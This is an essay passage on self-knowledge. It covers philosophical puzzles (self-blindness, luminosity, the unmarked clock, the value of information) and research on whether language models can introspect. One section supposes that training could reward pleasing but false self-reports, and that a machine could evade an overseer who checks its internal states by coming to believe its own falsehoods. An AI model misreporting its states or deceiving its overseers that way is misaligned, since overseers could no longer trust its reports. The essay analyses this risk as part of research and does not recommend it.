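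Even if George can be misled in this way, he would refuse to assert both halves of the sentence at once, and Barnett explains this by what the assertion would reveal about his beliefs. Suppose a test gives one point for correctly marking a statement true and deducts nine for marking it true wrongly. Marking a statement true is then worthwhile only for someone more than 90 per cent confident of it. If George marks "It will rain, but I don't believe it will" as true, he must be that confident of rain, which is good evidence that he does believe it will rain and so that the statement is false. If the test deducts only one point for a wrong mark, 51 per cent confidence is enough, and marking the statement true reveals little about what he believes. Under those rules a self-blind George might well mark it true, though a person who knew her own beliefs would not. Ordinary assertion resembles the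 first test, because people lose considerable credibility when they say things that turn out false.

These cases describe, without obvious contradiction, an agent who satisfies the familiar norms and is wrong about his own beliefs. They don't prove that self-blindness is possible, and Barnett doesn't claim that they do. Still, if there is a requirement to know one's beliefs, it is probably an additional norm that needs its own justification. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, argues that even if self-blindness is impossible, a belief and the belief that one has it could be two distinct states.

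### Smithies on ideal self-knowledge

Declan Smithies offers such a justification. *Smithies on Self-Knowledge of Beliefs* (2022) calls his thesis that rational thinkers will know all their beliefs "striking". He starts from what an agent could be justified in believing, rather than from what it could sensibly assert. Anyone who believes "It will rain, but I don't believe it will" believes that it will rain, which makes the second half false. A thoughtful agent can see this in advance, so Smithies concludes that nobody can be justified in believing the sentence.

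Suppose that George has good evidence that it will rain and good evidence that he doesn't believe it will. The sentence "It will rain, but I don't believe it will" is still not well supported for him, even though each half seems to be. Smithies thinks the best explanation is that believing something always gives an agent a decisive reason to think it has that belief, whatever its behaviour suggests. An ideal agent responds to all its reasons, and therefore knows what it believes. By this standard, Kate was less than ideally rational when she accepted her therapist's mistaken claim that she distrusts her mother, however trustworthy the therapist seemed.

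Barnett tests the starting point with another case. An oracle whose predictions have always come true tells Sylvie that she will not now come to believe any new conjunctions (claims of the form "p and q"). She has every reason to believe that this is the prediction and that it is true, so her evidence supports the conjunction "This is the prediction, and it is true". But believing this new conjunction would make it false. Barnett thinks she should still believe it. It would be foolish to press a button that gave her a false belief, but she is asking whether the conjunction is true, and her evidence shows that it is. Once she believes it, she can notice that she does and change her mind.

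Smithies could reply that Sylvie should believe each half and withhold belief from the whole. But then, even if George must not believe "It will rain, but I don't believe it will", Smithies could no longer conclude that George must not believe both halves. Without that step, the argument gives George no reason to correct his mistake about himself. This seems a serious difficulty, since any version of the argument needs that step.

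Smithies ties beliefs closely to conscious judgements, so that what a person believes is what she is disposed to judge when she considers the question. This makes beliefs easier to know. A contributor to *Book Symposium* (2021), a discussion of his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, objects that the account does not explain how people know their beliefs in the more usual sense. A manager might sincerely judge that her younger staff are as capable as her older staff, but never trust the younger ones with difficult work. On the usual view, her habits are part of what she believes, and her conscious judgement may be a poor guide to those habits.

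### Williamson's anti-luminosity argument

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, an agent is in a position to know that it does, and he argues that hardly any condition is luminous. Suppose a woman feels very cold at six in the morning and warm at noon. Her feelings change so slowly that she can't notice any difference from one millisecond to the next, and she considers all morning whether she feels cold.

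1. At six o'clock she feels cold.
2. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then, since she is considering the matter, she knows that she feels cold whenever she does.
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. Otherwise she would then be almost as confident of something false, and her earlier belief would have been too unreliable to count as knowledge.
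4. By the second step, she knows at six o'clock that she feels cold. By the third, she feels cold a millisecond later, and so she knows it then too. About 21.6 million repetitions take her to noon, when she must still feel cold.

Since she feels warm at noon, at least one of the first three steps is wrong, and Williamson rejects the second. The argument applies equally to beliefs. If an agent's confidence in rain declines very gradually, there will be a moment when the agent still believes that it will rain but is not in a position to know that it has this belief.

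The main reply, which Selim Berker developed in 2008, denies the third step. Perhaps feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are so closely connected that they stop together. A millisecond after the woman last feels cold, she would no longer believe that she does, so there would be no false belief nearby to make her earlier one unreliable. The reply works only if the connection is extremely tight, because Williamson can say that her confidence fades gradually and is still high just after the feeling has gone. The reply therefore needs something like the link Shoemaker tried to establish between a state and knowledge of it.

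Smithies answers that the woman's ignorance results from her limited powers of discrimination, a limitation an ideal agent would not have. But an agent can be perfectly rational and have poor eyesight, and it is not obvious why its awareness of its own states should be different. Barnett makes the more limited point that even if Williamson's argument succeeds, the woman may correctly believe that she feels cold whenever she does. Williamson would then have shown only that her true beliefs sometimes fall short of knowledge, and rationality could still require true beliefs about one's own beliefs.

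### The unmarked clock

Limited discrimination also makes it hard for an agent to know how confident it should be. In *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, Elga (2013) uses an example from Williamson and David Christensen in which someone glances at an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. In a simplified version, whenever the hand is at minute n, the rational response to a glance is a credence of one third in each of n−1, n and n+1, and the agent knows this rule.

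Suppose the hand is at n and the agent responds rationally. Its credence that the hand is at n−1 or n+1 is then 2/3. But the agent is unsure where the hand is, so it is also unsure what its credence ought to be.

| Possible position of the hand | Agent's credence in this position | Rational credence in "n−1 or n+1" if the hand is there |
|---|---|---|
| n−1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| n | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| n+1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

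If the hand were at n−1, for instance, the rational credences would be one third each in n−2, n−1 and n, and only the middle one of these makes the claim true. The agent's expectation of the rational credence is therefore

1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9.

So the agent is 2/3 confident of a proposition but expects the rational credence in it to be only 4/9. It resembles Elga's character Pangloss, who is 99 per cent confident that peace talks will succeed but thinks he is probably too optimistic. Pangloss is plainly irrational, but the agent looking at the clock seems to have done nothing wrong.

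The agent violates a principle that Elga calls Rational Reflection. It requires that

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H),

where P is the agent's credences, H is any claim, and P′ is a set of credences that might be the ideal ones for its situation. An agent that follows the principle has a credence in H equal to its expectation of the ideal credence. Elga shows that this leaves no room for doubt about what is rational. Let H be the claim that P′ is ideal. The left side is then 1, so P′ must be certain of its own ideality, and the same goes for every set of credences that the agent thinks might be ideal. But some doubt is reasonable. If ground control warns a pilot that he probably lacks oxygen, and that this would subtly impair his reasoning without his noticing, he should not be certain that his credences are ideal, even if his air supply was fine all along.

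Elga replaces the principle with one that takes account of what the agent would learn if it found out which credences were ideal:

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H | P′ is ideal).

If the agent learned that the ideal credences were those for a hand at n−1, it would know that the hand was at n−1 and be certain of the claim. It would also be certain of the claim if the ideal credences were those for n+1, but if they were those for n, it would be certain that the claim was false. The average of 1, 1 and 0 is 2/3, the agent's actual credence. Pangloss still fails the new test, because learning that a lower credence was ideal would give him no special evidence that the talks would succeed.

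If the rule is correct, the clock example also shows that an agent cannot both know its present credences exactly and be certain that it has responded rationally. If it could do both, it would notice that its credences were centred on n and infer that the hand was at n, which it cannot learn from a glance.

McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that ideal agents should be subject only to random error, and that the clock cases ignore this. The agent's error in these cases is systematic, because its credences are always centred on the hand's true position. Whenever it is 2/3 confident that the hand is not at the centre of those credences, it is wrong. Suppose instead that a glance gives the agent a definite reading, which it can introspect, and that the reading is equally likely to be correct, one minute early or one minute late. The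 agent would still spread its credence over three positions, but the hand would be off-centre two thirds of the time, and the puzzle would disappear. The dispute is partly about whether looking at something always produces an inner reading that the agent can identify exactly.

### The cost of failed introspection

If an agent really can be in the position that Elga describes, it will sometimes have reason to refuse free information. This contradicts a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, which implies that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. If E ranges over the things it might learn and a over the available acts, then

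Σ P(E) × max EU(a | E) ≥ max EU(a).

The left side is the value the agent expects if it chooses the best act after each observation, and the right side is the value it expects if it chooses now. Choosing separately for each observation can't be worse, because the agent could always choose the same act every time. Suppose a one-dollar bet at even odds has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so its expected value is zero. A free tip is equally likely to raise the chance to 70 per cent or lower it to 30 per cent. An agent that bets only after a good tip expects to gain 20 cents.

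*Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow 2017) applies this to the unmarked clock. The agent can buy one of two 60-cent tickets, or neither. One pays $1 if the hand is at an odd minute, and the other pays $1 if it is at an even minute. Without looking, the agent thinks odd and even are equally likely, so it buys neither. If it looks and the hand is at 53, it will give one third credence to each of 52, 53 and 54. It will then be two thirds confident that the minute is even, and will buy the losing ticket. If the hand is at an even minute, it will buy the ticket for odd. The agent can work out in advance that if it looked, it would lose 60 cents wherever the hand was, so it should prefer not to look.

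Good's proof fails here because it assumes that the things the agent might learn are mutually exclusive. When the hand is at 53, the agent learns that the hand is between 52 and 54, and when the hand is at 52, it learns that the hand is between 51 and 53. Both can be true, so the agent can't tell from what it has learned which of the two it was. If it could, it would know exactly where the hand was. Positive introspection fails as well. When the hand is at 52, the agent knows that the hand is not at 54. But it thinks the hand may be at 53, in which case it wouldn't know that the hand is not at 54. So it doesn't know that it knows this.

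Ahmed and Salow use an ancient story to argue that an agent can act on evidence that it can't identify. A dog comes to a place where three paths meet, smells that its quarry did not take two of them, and runs down the third. The dog acts sensibly on its belief without knowing that it has one. The problem can also survive the objection that a glance would give more credence to the central position than to its neighbours. If the tickets are suitably priced, the problem remains whenever each neighbour gets more than 25 per cent, and being rational doesn't guarantee sharper eyesight than that. Looking would help if the agent gave 80 per cent to the true minute and 10 per cent to each neighbour.

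Not every failure of introspection makes information harmful. Bob's smoke alarm can't hurt him, because its silence leaves him as uncertain as he was before. Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that free information is never harmful to an agent that learns only truths and has positive introspection, provided that no two things it might learn overlap unless one includes the other. Truth and positive introspection alone are not enough. Suppose a machine has one fault, which is equally likely to be in the pump, the valve or the pipe. One sensor sends a message if the pump is sound, and another sends one if the pipe is sound. An agent that takes in the messages but never notices a missing one will think, when the pump is faulty, that the fault is in the pump or the valve. When the pipe is faulty, it will think the fault is in the valve or the pipe. Now suppose the agent can pay 45 cents for a ticket that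 pays $1 if the valve is faulty. Without the messages it would refuse, since the ticket seems worth 33 cents. With them it always buys, and loses about 12 cents on average. If it noticed missing messages, it would locate the fault every time.

These losses give an agent a practical reason to know its own mind, but they may also suggest that the clock cases misdescribe evidence. Ahmed and Salow mention a variant in which the agent sees the hand for slightly longer at odd minutes, long enough to read it exactly, but cannot tell that the look was longer. Looking would then make the agent more confident that the minute was odd, whether it was odd or even, so an agent that wanted to believe this could get the belief by looking. Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that nobody can rig an honest inquiry in this way, and that the best explanation is that agents always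 have access to what their evidence is. If he is right, a rational agent could not be in the position the clock cases describe. In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow develops a compromise on which agents sometimes lack this access, but never when they could rationally suspect that they lack it.

An agent that lacks access can still benefit from the clock without looking at it. Ahmed and Salow point out that making an act depend on the true answer to a question is always worthwhile if doing so is free, even if the agent never learns the answer. For example, a machine with sharper sensors could read the hand and buy the right ticket for the agent.

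## Whether a machine built to reason well would know itself better than people do

A machine with good sensors can read a clock more accurately than a person can, but it is less obvious that it would know its own mind more accurately, because good senses and sound reasoning give an agent no information about its own states. Some writers expect machines to have an advantage because a program can read its own memory, or because it may lack the human motives for flattering itself. Others argue that accurate self-knowledge helps an agent reach its goals, or that an agent can find out what it believes by reasoning well about the world. Any of these might let a machine know itself better than people know themselves, even if an engineer with a copy of it could learn everything it knows.

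### Reading one's own memory

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, argues that programs can have much greater powers of self-awareness than people, because a designer can let a program read every component of its own state and memory. Bryson (2009), in *Crudy Cheesy Second Rate Consciousness*, gives the everyday example of debugging software, which can show exactly which instruction a program is executing and which values are in its memory. People have nothing comparable. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, remarks that a person can remember a birthday party but not the work of the hippocampus that stored the memory. He lists better support for introspection among the advantages that other minds could have over human ones. People cannot observe how they allocate attention, form memories or strengthen skills, so they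 cannot deliberately adjust these processes.

McCarthy thought that a program needs more than readable memory to know itself. In *Todd Moody's Zombies* (1997), he considers a program that works through a stack of subgoals. It can follow the stack without being able to observe it, which would require forming sentences about its goals and reasoning with them. Such a program might spend an hour on the subgoal "find a route" without detecting that it was stuck. McCarthy found the same gap in reason maintenance systems, which record the grounds for each belief so that they can withdraw it if those grounds fail. These systems held the information needed to answer "Why do I believe p?", but they had no routine for producing the answer from the record.

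The argument from access therefore needs a second premise, that the program can interpret what it reads. The robots McCarthy had in mind could do this easily because they store their beliefs as sentences of logic. It is much harder for a neural network, which learns its own way of storing information. Suppose a small network uses two numbers to track whether it is raining and whether a bridge is closed. Rain adds 1 to both numbers. A closed bridge adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The first number is then 1 if it is raining and the bridge is open, but also if it is dry and the bridge is closed. A network that read only this number, however accurately, could not tell which was true. It would have to read both numbers and know that half their sum indicates rain and half their difference indicates a closed bridge. A large language model contains billions of numbers, and nobody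 knows how to interpret all of them.

McCarthy noted that we can't express what a person or robot knows about its situation in terms of neural or machine states. Yudkowsky expected an early AI to understand only small parts of itself, because understanding a complex system takes intelligence, even when that system is oneself. He also warned that the familiar strengths of computer programs might not carry over to a real AI, which he thought was no more a computer program than a person is a cell.

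These objections show that having access to its internal numbers doesn't tell a machine what they mean, but with access it can at least try to find out. It could record the numbers in a million situations and check which combinations correlate with rain, which people cannot do with their own neurons.

Access is more immediately useful for finding the causes of a decision. A program can save its complete state, restore it later and repeat a decision with one input changed, whereas a shopper cannot choose her stockings again with the pairs rearranged and her memory of the first choice erased. Changing one input at a time can still miss causes. Suppose the delivery program estimated that a plan would run 42 minutes late, and that rain accounted for 7 of those minutes and the closed bridge for 6. Without the rain the estimate is 35 minutes, and without the closed bridge it is 36, so the program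 rejects the plan both times. From these two tests it might conclude that neither had affected its decision. When it removes both, the estimate falls to 29 and it approves the plan. Thirty such inputs have more than a billion combinations, so the program could test only a few of them. Even so, it would have much better evidence than people who have to judge which causes seem plausible.

Access helps less with beliefs that an agent lacks. Bob, whose smoke alarm was silent, never noticed that he didn't know of a fire. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), McCarthy's review of a book by Roger Penrose, explains why noticing this can be difficult even for a machine that reasons well. A robot can usually establish by simple deduction that it knows a telephone number. To conclude that it doesn't know the number and can't work it out, the robot must show that the number does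 not follow from its beliefs. Because everything follows from inconsistent beliefs, this would require showing that its beliefs are consistent. But Gödel proved that a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy proposed that the robot conclude only that, if its beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them.

### Leaving out self-deception

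People are sometimes wrong about themselves because the error makes them look better. An engineer has no reason to build this tendency into a machine. McCarthy called many aspects of human self-awareness "bugs" that nobody would want in a computer, and he thought robots did not need human emotions. Yudkowsky's list of the advantages of AI includes freedom from features that helped our ancestors reproduce but conflict with what people now want. His examples are about diet, exercise and boredom, and self-deception would be another if von Hippel and Trivers are right that it evolved because it helps people deceive others.

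The argument applies only to errors that people have a motive to make. A machine that kept no record of what influenced its choices would be as ignorant of those influences as the shoppers were, even if it didn't care about its image.

Training can also recreate the motive. Developers commonly ask people to rate a language model's answers, then train the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. Raters usually can't check a report about the model's internal states the way they can check a sum. Suppose they approve of the answer "I can't tell why I chose that" 40 per cent of the time and a tidy explanation 70 per cent. Training will favour the tidy explanation whether or not it is true, even though nobody intended this.

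Imitating people could have a similar effect. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* expects that if a model reaches the same results as people by different means, its reports about itself will tend to hide the difference. The contributor is unsure whether training a model to notice its own confusion would improve its introspection or only its ability to judge when a person would be confused.

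A model might represent its reasons accurately and still report different ones, so a false report need not reflect a false belief. But self-deception could help a machine deceive others, as it may help people. An overseer who could read the machine's internal states might catch far more lies than human listeners do. If the overseer penalised every mismatch between those states and the machine's reports, the machine could avoid the penalty either by reporting the truth or by coming to believe the falsehood.

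Strategic rivals could create the same pressure. If programs bid for contracts and could inspect one another's memories, a program that overestimated its own punctuality might win work that a well-calibrated one would lose. Its rivals would find no lie, because it would believe its own estimate. It would later miss deadlines, but its owner might still gain overall. So good design does not guarantee accurate self-knowledge. Training must also reward true self-reports over pleasing ones, which requires an independent way to check them.

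### Paying for an accurate self-model

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any capable agent would want to know itself better, whatever its goals. Such an agent can alter its own software or hardware. Some alterations would damage its ability to reach its goals, while others would help it for the rest of its existence. It needs a good model of itself to tell them apart, so an agent without one has a strong reason to build it.

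The obvious objection is that self-models cost time and memory. Good's theorem about the value of information does not help here, because it applies only to free observations. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard of rationality for limited machines in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better in the same environment:

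l* = argmax V(l, M, E), for l in L(M),

where M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the environment, and V is the expected utility of running program l. The definition does not require the program to have a self-model. If every second spent on self-examination is worth more when spent on the task, the best program will not examine itself at all.

Suppose the delivery program can check its own reasoning for 1 cent per decision, and the check catches one mistake in every 500 decisions. If a mistake costs $3, the check saves 0.6 cents per decision and isn't worth running. If a mistake costs $20, it saves 4 cents and is worth running. A bounded agent would therefore know itself well in some respects and badly in others, depending on how much its mistakes cost.

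Omohundro's argument is strongest for lasting changes. An improvement that saves a tenth of a cent per decision is worth $1,000 over a million decisions, which could pay for a lot of self-study. McCarthy likewise expected self-awareness to be useful mainly in programs that carry on a continuing activity, rather than those that compute one answer and stop. He saw little use in the thought "I am aware that I am aware". It would be more useful for a robot to know that it will be aware if its battery runs low, or that it may not be if a sensor is broken. A robot that acquired self-knowledge only when the benefit justified the effort would have many such thoughts about the reliability of its own awareness, but little reason to form the endless series of beliefs about beliefs that positive introspection requires.

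Browning and Veit, in *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs*, apply similar reasoning to research methods. They suggest that biologists ask which forms of introspection would help an animal more than they burden it, given how it lives. Machines have no biological fitness, but researchers can ask what introspection would be worth having given the machine's intended purpose. For example, a care robot might need concepts of mental states much like our own, because it has to understand the people it looks after. Browning and Veit warn that a machine could match people on a test of introspection yet work quite differently inside. For animals, they recommend several independent tests that rest on different assumptions, which seems good advice for machines too.

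They also think researchers have an advantage with machines, because researchers understand how computers process information much better than how brains do. This advantage is smaller for a trained neural network than for a hand-written program. Engineers choose the network's architecture and what to reward, but they don't choose the mechanisms that develop during training. A network's purpose is therefore only weak evidence about whether it introspects.

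### Answering questions about belief by looking at the world

An agent may be able to find out what it believes without examining its internal states. Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that a person asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the same evidence as she would if asked whether there will be one. In general, she can answer "Do I believe that p?" by considering whether p is true. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief. Shoemaker's self-blind George would answer questions about his beliefs in the same way.

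It is puzzling that the method works, since troop movements are evidence about war and not about anyone's mind. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), explains it by saying that the woman settles what she believes by making up her mind, instead of discovering a belief that was already there. The method gives the right answer as long as her beliefs really do depend on her reasons. Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), treats the method as an inference that follows a rule:

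If p, believe that you believe that p.

Anyone who applies the rule must first conclude that p. She then believes p, so her belief about herself is true even if she is wrong about the war.

For an agent that always meets its norms, the method is exact and has wider uses. Such an agent believes whatever its evidence supports, so it can discover its beliefs by assessing the evidence. Its credence in rain is the probability of rain given its evidence. It can predict its choice by working out which act has the highest expected utility, and it will be right unless there is a tie or its situation changes. People cannot rely on this method to the same extent, because their habits and old beliefs don't always follow their considered judgements. The manager who sincerely judges that her younger staff are capable, but never gives them difficult work, would misjudge her own attitudes if she used it.

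A program can make the same mistake. Suppose the delivery program plans its routes from a stored note that the bridge is open. When an operator asks whether it believes the bridge is open, it checks today's traffic notices and answers no. The answer is right about the bridge, but the program keeps sending drivers there. It would have to examine its own memory to find the outdated note.

Even rare departures from the norm are a serious problem for an agent that wants to repair itself. Suppose a fault makes the program occasionally ignore the weather forecast, so that it departs from its norm in 200 of 10,000 decisions. If it predicts each decision by working out what it ought to decide, its predictions are 98 per cent accurate, but they are wrong in all 200 faulty cases, which are the ones that need repair.

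A crude monitor that watched the actual computation could be less accurate than reasoning from norms but more useful. If 200 of 10,000 decisions were faulty, and the monitor flagged 60 per cent of the faulty ones and 5 per cent of the sound ones, it would classify about 94 per cent of all decisions correctly. It would flag 610 decisions, of which 120 would be faulty, whereas an engineer who picked 610 at random would expect to find about 12 faulty ones. An agent can reason from norms to what it would do if it worked properly, but it needs other evidence to find out whether it does work properly.

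The method may also fail to give an agent any advantage over outsiders. The LessWrong discussion *Introspection in LLMs* describes a person who finds out whether he knows where a dish is by asking himself where it is. He thinks "in the cupboard" and concludes that he knows. The contributor who gives the example doubts that this person is introspective, and suggests that he would lack our usual advantage over an observer in knowing our own states. An engineer with a copy of a program could ask the copy the same question and draw the same conclusion.

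### Whether language models already introspect better

Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *Introspective Machines* that language models may already be able to genuinely introspect, and may even do so better than people. They suggest that the models' processing power and skill at finding patterns could give them more sophisticated theories of mind than ours, and so make them more reliable about themselves. This fits their broader view, defended in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

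Cappelen and Dever reject five objections. One is that the training data give a model no direct route to knowledge of itself, and another is that a model's knowledge is static while its mental states keep changing. The other three are that reinforcement learning distorts self-reports, that models deny having inner experience, and that models mimic language without understanding it.

A better theory of mind would probably help most in explaining the causes of behaviour, which people also explain using theories. It is less clear whether such a theory would improve introspection. A model that inferred its reasons from a good general theory would have a useful self-model, but it could apply the same theory to any other system whose behaviour it could observe. Most human writing about minds is about human minds, so a theory that a model learned from it might be very accurate about people but wrong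 about the model.

Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* challenges the idea that current language models introspect. She argues that introspection needs a persistent subject who has the mental states and continues to exist while examining them. A provider may handle each step of a conversation as a separate event, perhaps in different data centres, and nothing seems to connect the steps the way memory and personality connect the stages of a person's life. A model that talks about its feelings may be like the diary of a fictional character, which can be full of self-examination even though the character doesn't exist. This objection depends on how companies currently build and run the models, so it would have less force against a machine with lasting memories and goals.

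Her next objection relies on Shoemaker's point that a woman who introspects and finds that she is in pain can't be right that someone is in pain but wrong about who it is. Zakharova argues that language models can make this kind of mistake, because their self-reports draw on public text that could equally support a claim about another system. Quoting from memory, Yudkowsky gives the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's remark that his program Cyc knew there was a thing called Cyc but not that it was Cyc. An engineer could partly solve the problem by giving a program a channel that carries only its own readings, as a fuel gauge connects to only one tank. But McCarthy thought that the boundary between a computer system and its surroundings could be somewhat arbitrary, and in that case it may be unclear which readings are the system's own.

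Zakharova also argues that definitions like Kammerer and Frankish's fail to distinguish introspection from the self-regulation found in many systems that clearly don't introspect. This is a good reason to require that a system form beliefs about its states instead of just reacting to them, but it doesn't show that a machine could never meet that requirement.

*Looking Inward* found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that this kind of advantage can come from differences between the models rather than from introspection. Neither paper compares models' self-knowledge with people's, so Cappelen and Dever's claim that models may introspect better than people remains speculative.

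### How the comparison depends on what the agent wants to know

A designed agent could also use its records to judge its own reliability. McCarthy wanted robots to keep a journal of physical and intellectual events so that they could refer to their past beliefs and actions. If a machine finds that it was right 80 per cent of the time when it claimed 90 per cent confidence, it can lower its stated confidence, whereas people often misremember how sure they were. The journal is less useful when the machine never learns the outcome, as with rejected delivery plans, and it goes out of date when the machine changes itself.

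| Object of self-knowledge | Who is favoured | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Present states | The designed agent, for states that it stores in a form it can interpret | A person may do better than a network that cannot interpret its own states or has learned to give pleasing reports, especially about something as vivid as a strong pain. |
| Causes of judgements | The designed agent | It must be able to repeat decisions with changed inputs, and to afford enough repetitions to find causes that work together. |
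| Future behaviour | The designed agent, in familiar situations | It must follow its norms reliably, or have a model of its departures from them. The advantage shrinks if its inputs or code may change. |
| Own reliability | Neither by design alone; the designed agent if it keeps good records | It must learn how its judgements turned out, and its training must reward accurate confidence. |

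## What tests of introspection in language models have found

Developers first train today's language models to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and then to give answers that raters like or that solve set problems. Experiments on these models can test whether a machine with access to its own states knows more about itself than an outsider does, and whether training for pleasing answers distorts its reports. They can't show how well an ideal rational agent would know itself, because nobody designed the models to be ideal rational agents.

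### Imitation of human self-reports

Language models are trained on many descriptions that people have given of their own thinking, so a model can produce a convincing self-report without examining itself. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its answer listed six steps and included a claim to have read the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. Gemini was most likely imitating how human writers talk about their work, so Comșa and Shanahan don't count the report as introspection.

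Comșa and Shanahan then asked Gemini about its temperature, a setting with no human counterpart that controls how often a language model picks an unlikely next word. At a low temperature, Gemini described its recent replies as consistent and unsurprising, and correctly concluded that the setting was low. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report. But Gemini inferred the temperature from its own output, and anyone else could have done the same.

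Song and colleagues found that models are bad at inferring their own temperature. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence, sometimes a factual one and sometimes a "crazy" one, and then to judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, they did no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did. This illustrates why Song and colleagues require privileged access, since developers gain nothing by asking a model about itself if another model's guess would be just as good.

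Temperature is unusually hard to introspect on, though, because it takes effect only when the model picks a word, after the network has finished its calculation. The network therefore has no direct trace of it. A fairer test would use something the network itself contains or computes.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour can. Suppose a model would continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo". If the researchers ask what the second letter of its answer would be, the right reply is "o". The model has to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 such questions with the right replies. They also trained a second model on the same kind of facts about the first. Then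 they tested both on tasks that neither had seen during this training.

Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted them correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent when predicting GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples, so more training didn't close the gap. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

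The models also seemed to use information about themselves that was not in the examples. The examples gave only a model's single most likely answer, but the models learned to predict how often they would give each of several answers. On one task, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 when Llama learned to predict itself, but only to 21.3 when the other model predicted Llama. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, without any new questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, it predicted its new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and its old ones 21.7 per cent.

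Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reports the letter or other property it was asked about. This resembles the transparency of belief, in which a person finds out whether she expects a war by considering whether one is likely. If Binder and colleagues are right, the model has an advantage only over outsiders who have to learn from examples, not over an engineer who can run a copy of Llama on the same task.

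The ability was also narrow. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After it, they still struggled to predict the third word of their output or the name of the main character in a story they would write, and they couldn't detect biases in their own answers. The training also didn't consistently improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

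In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald object that Llama might predict itself better than GPT-4o does simply because no other model is as similar to Llama. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ in a grammatical detail, they measured a model's preference as

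Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model would produce the sentence. They also asked each model outright which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near twin.

They found no such advantage. Within a single model, answers and probabilities were only weakly correlated, never above 0.25, and a model's answers correlated with a very similar model's probabilities about as well as with its own. The results were similar when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text. Yet the models judged grammar fairly accurately whether measured by their answers or their probabilities. The models seem to have two only loosely connected kinds of grammatical knowledge, one for producing sentences and one for answering questions about them.

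These findings conflict less than they seem to. Song, Hu and Mahowald did not fine-tune their models, and the models in *Looking Inward* could barely predict themselves before fine-tuning either. But *Looking Inward* did not compare any model with a very similar one, so similarity may explain part of the advantage it found.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested newer models without fine-tuning, on four tasks that they call Introspect-Bench. A model has to:

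- predict a particular word in its reply, up to the tenth;
- predict which side it will take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length;
- work out which of five similar questions produced one of its replies;
- write clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word.

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Every model scored above 90 per cent on the clue task, so it adds little evidence. On the task with five questions, where guessing would give 20 per cent, scores ranged from 36 to 61 per cent. The comparison between models does not account for how similar the models are, so the near-twins objection applies here too.

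The ethical dilemmas show how hard it can be to tell self-prediction from ordinary thinking. Naphade and colleagues recorded how often a model chose each side after written reasoning (p), how often it predicted that it would choose each side (p′), and how often it chose each side when it had to answer at once (p\*). They measured the distance between the reasoned choices and each of the others with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

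KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

which is zero when p and q are the same. If a model chooses one side 80 per cent of the time after reasoning, a prediction of 70 per cent gives a divergence of 0.03, and immediate answers split evenly between the sides give 0.19.

The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. The model may have known in advance how its reasoning would turn out, or the request for a prediction may only have made it think harder about the dilemma. When Naphade and colleagues looked inside a smaller model, they found that asking for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. They conjecture that this led to a more careful analysis, which would support the second explanation.

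### Injected concepts

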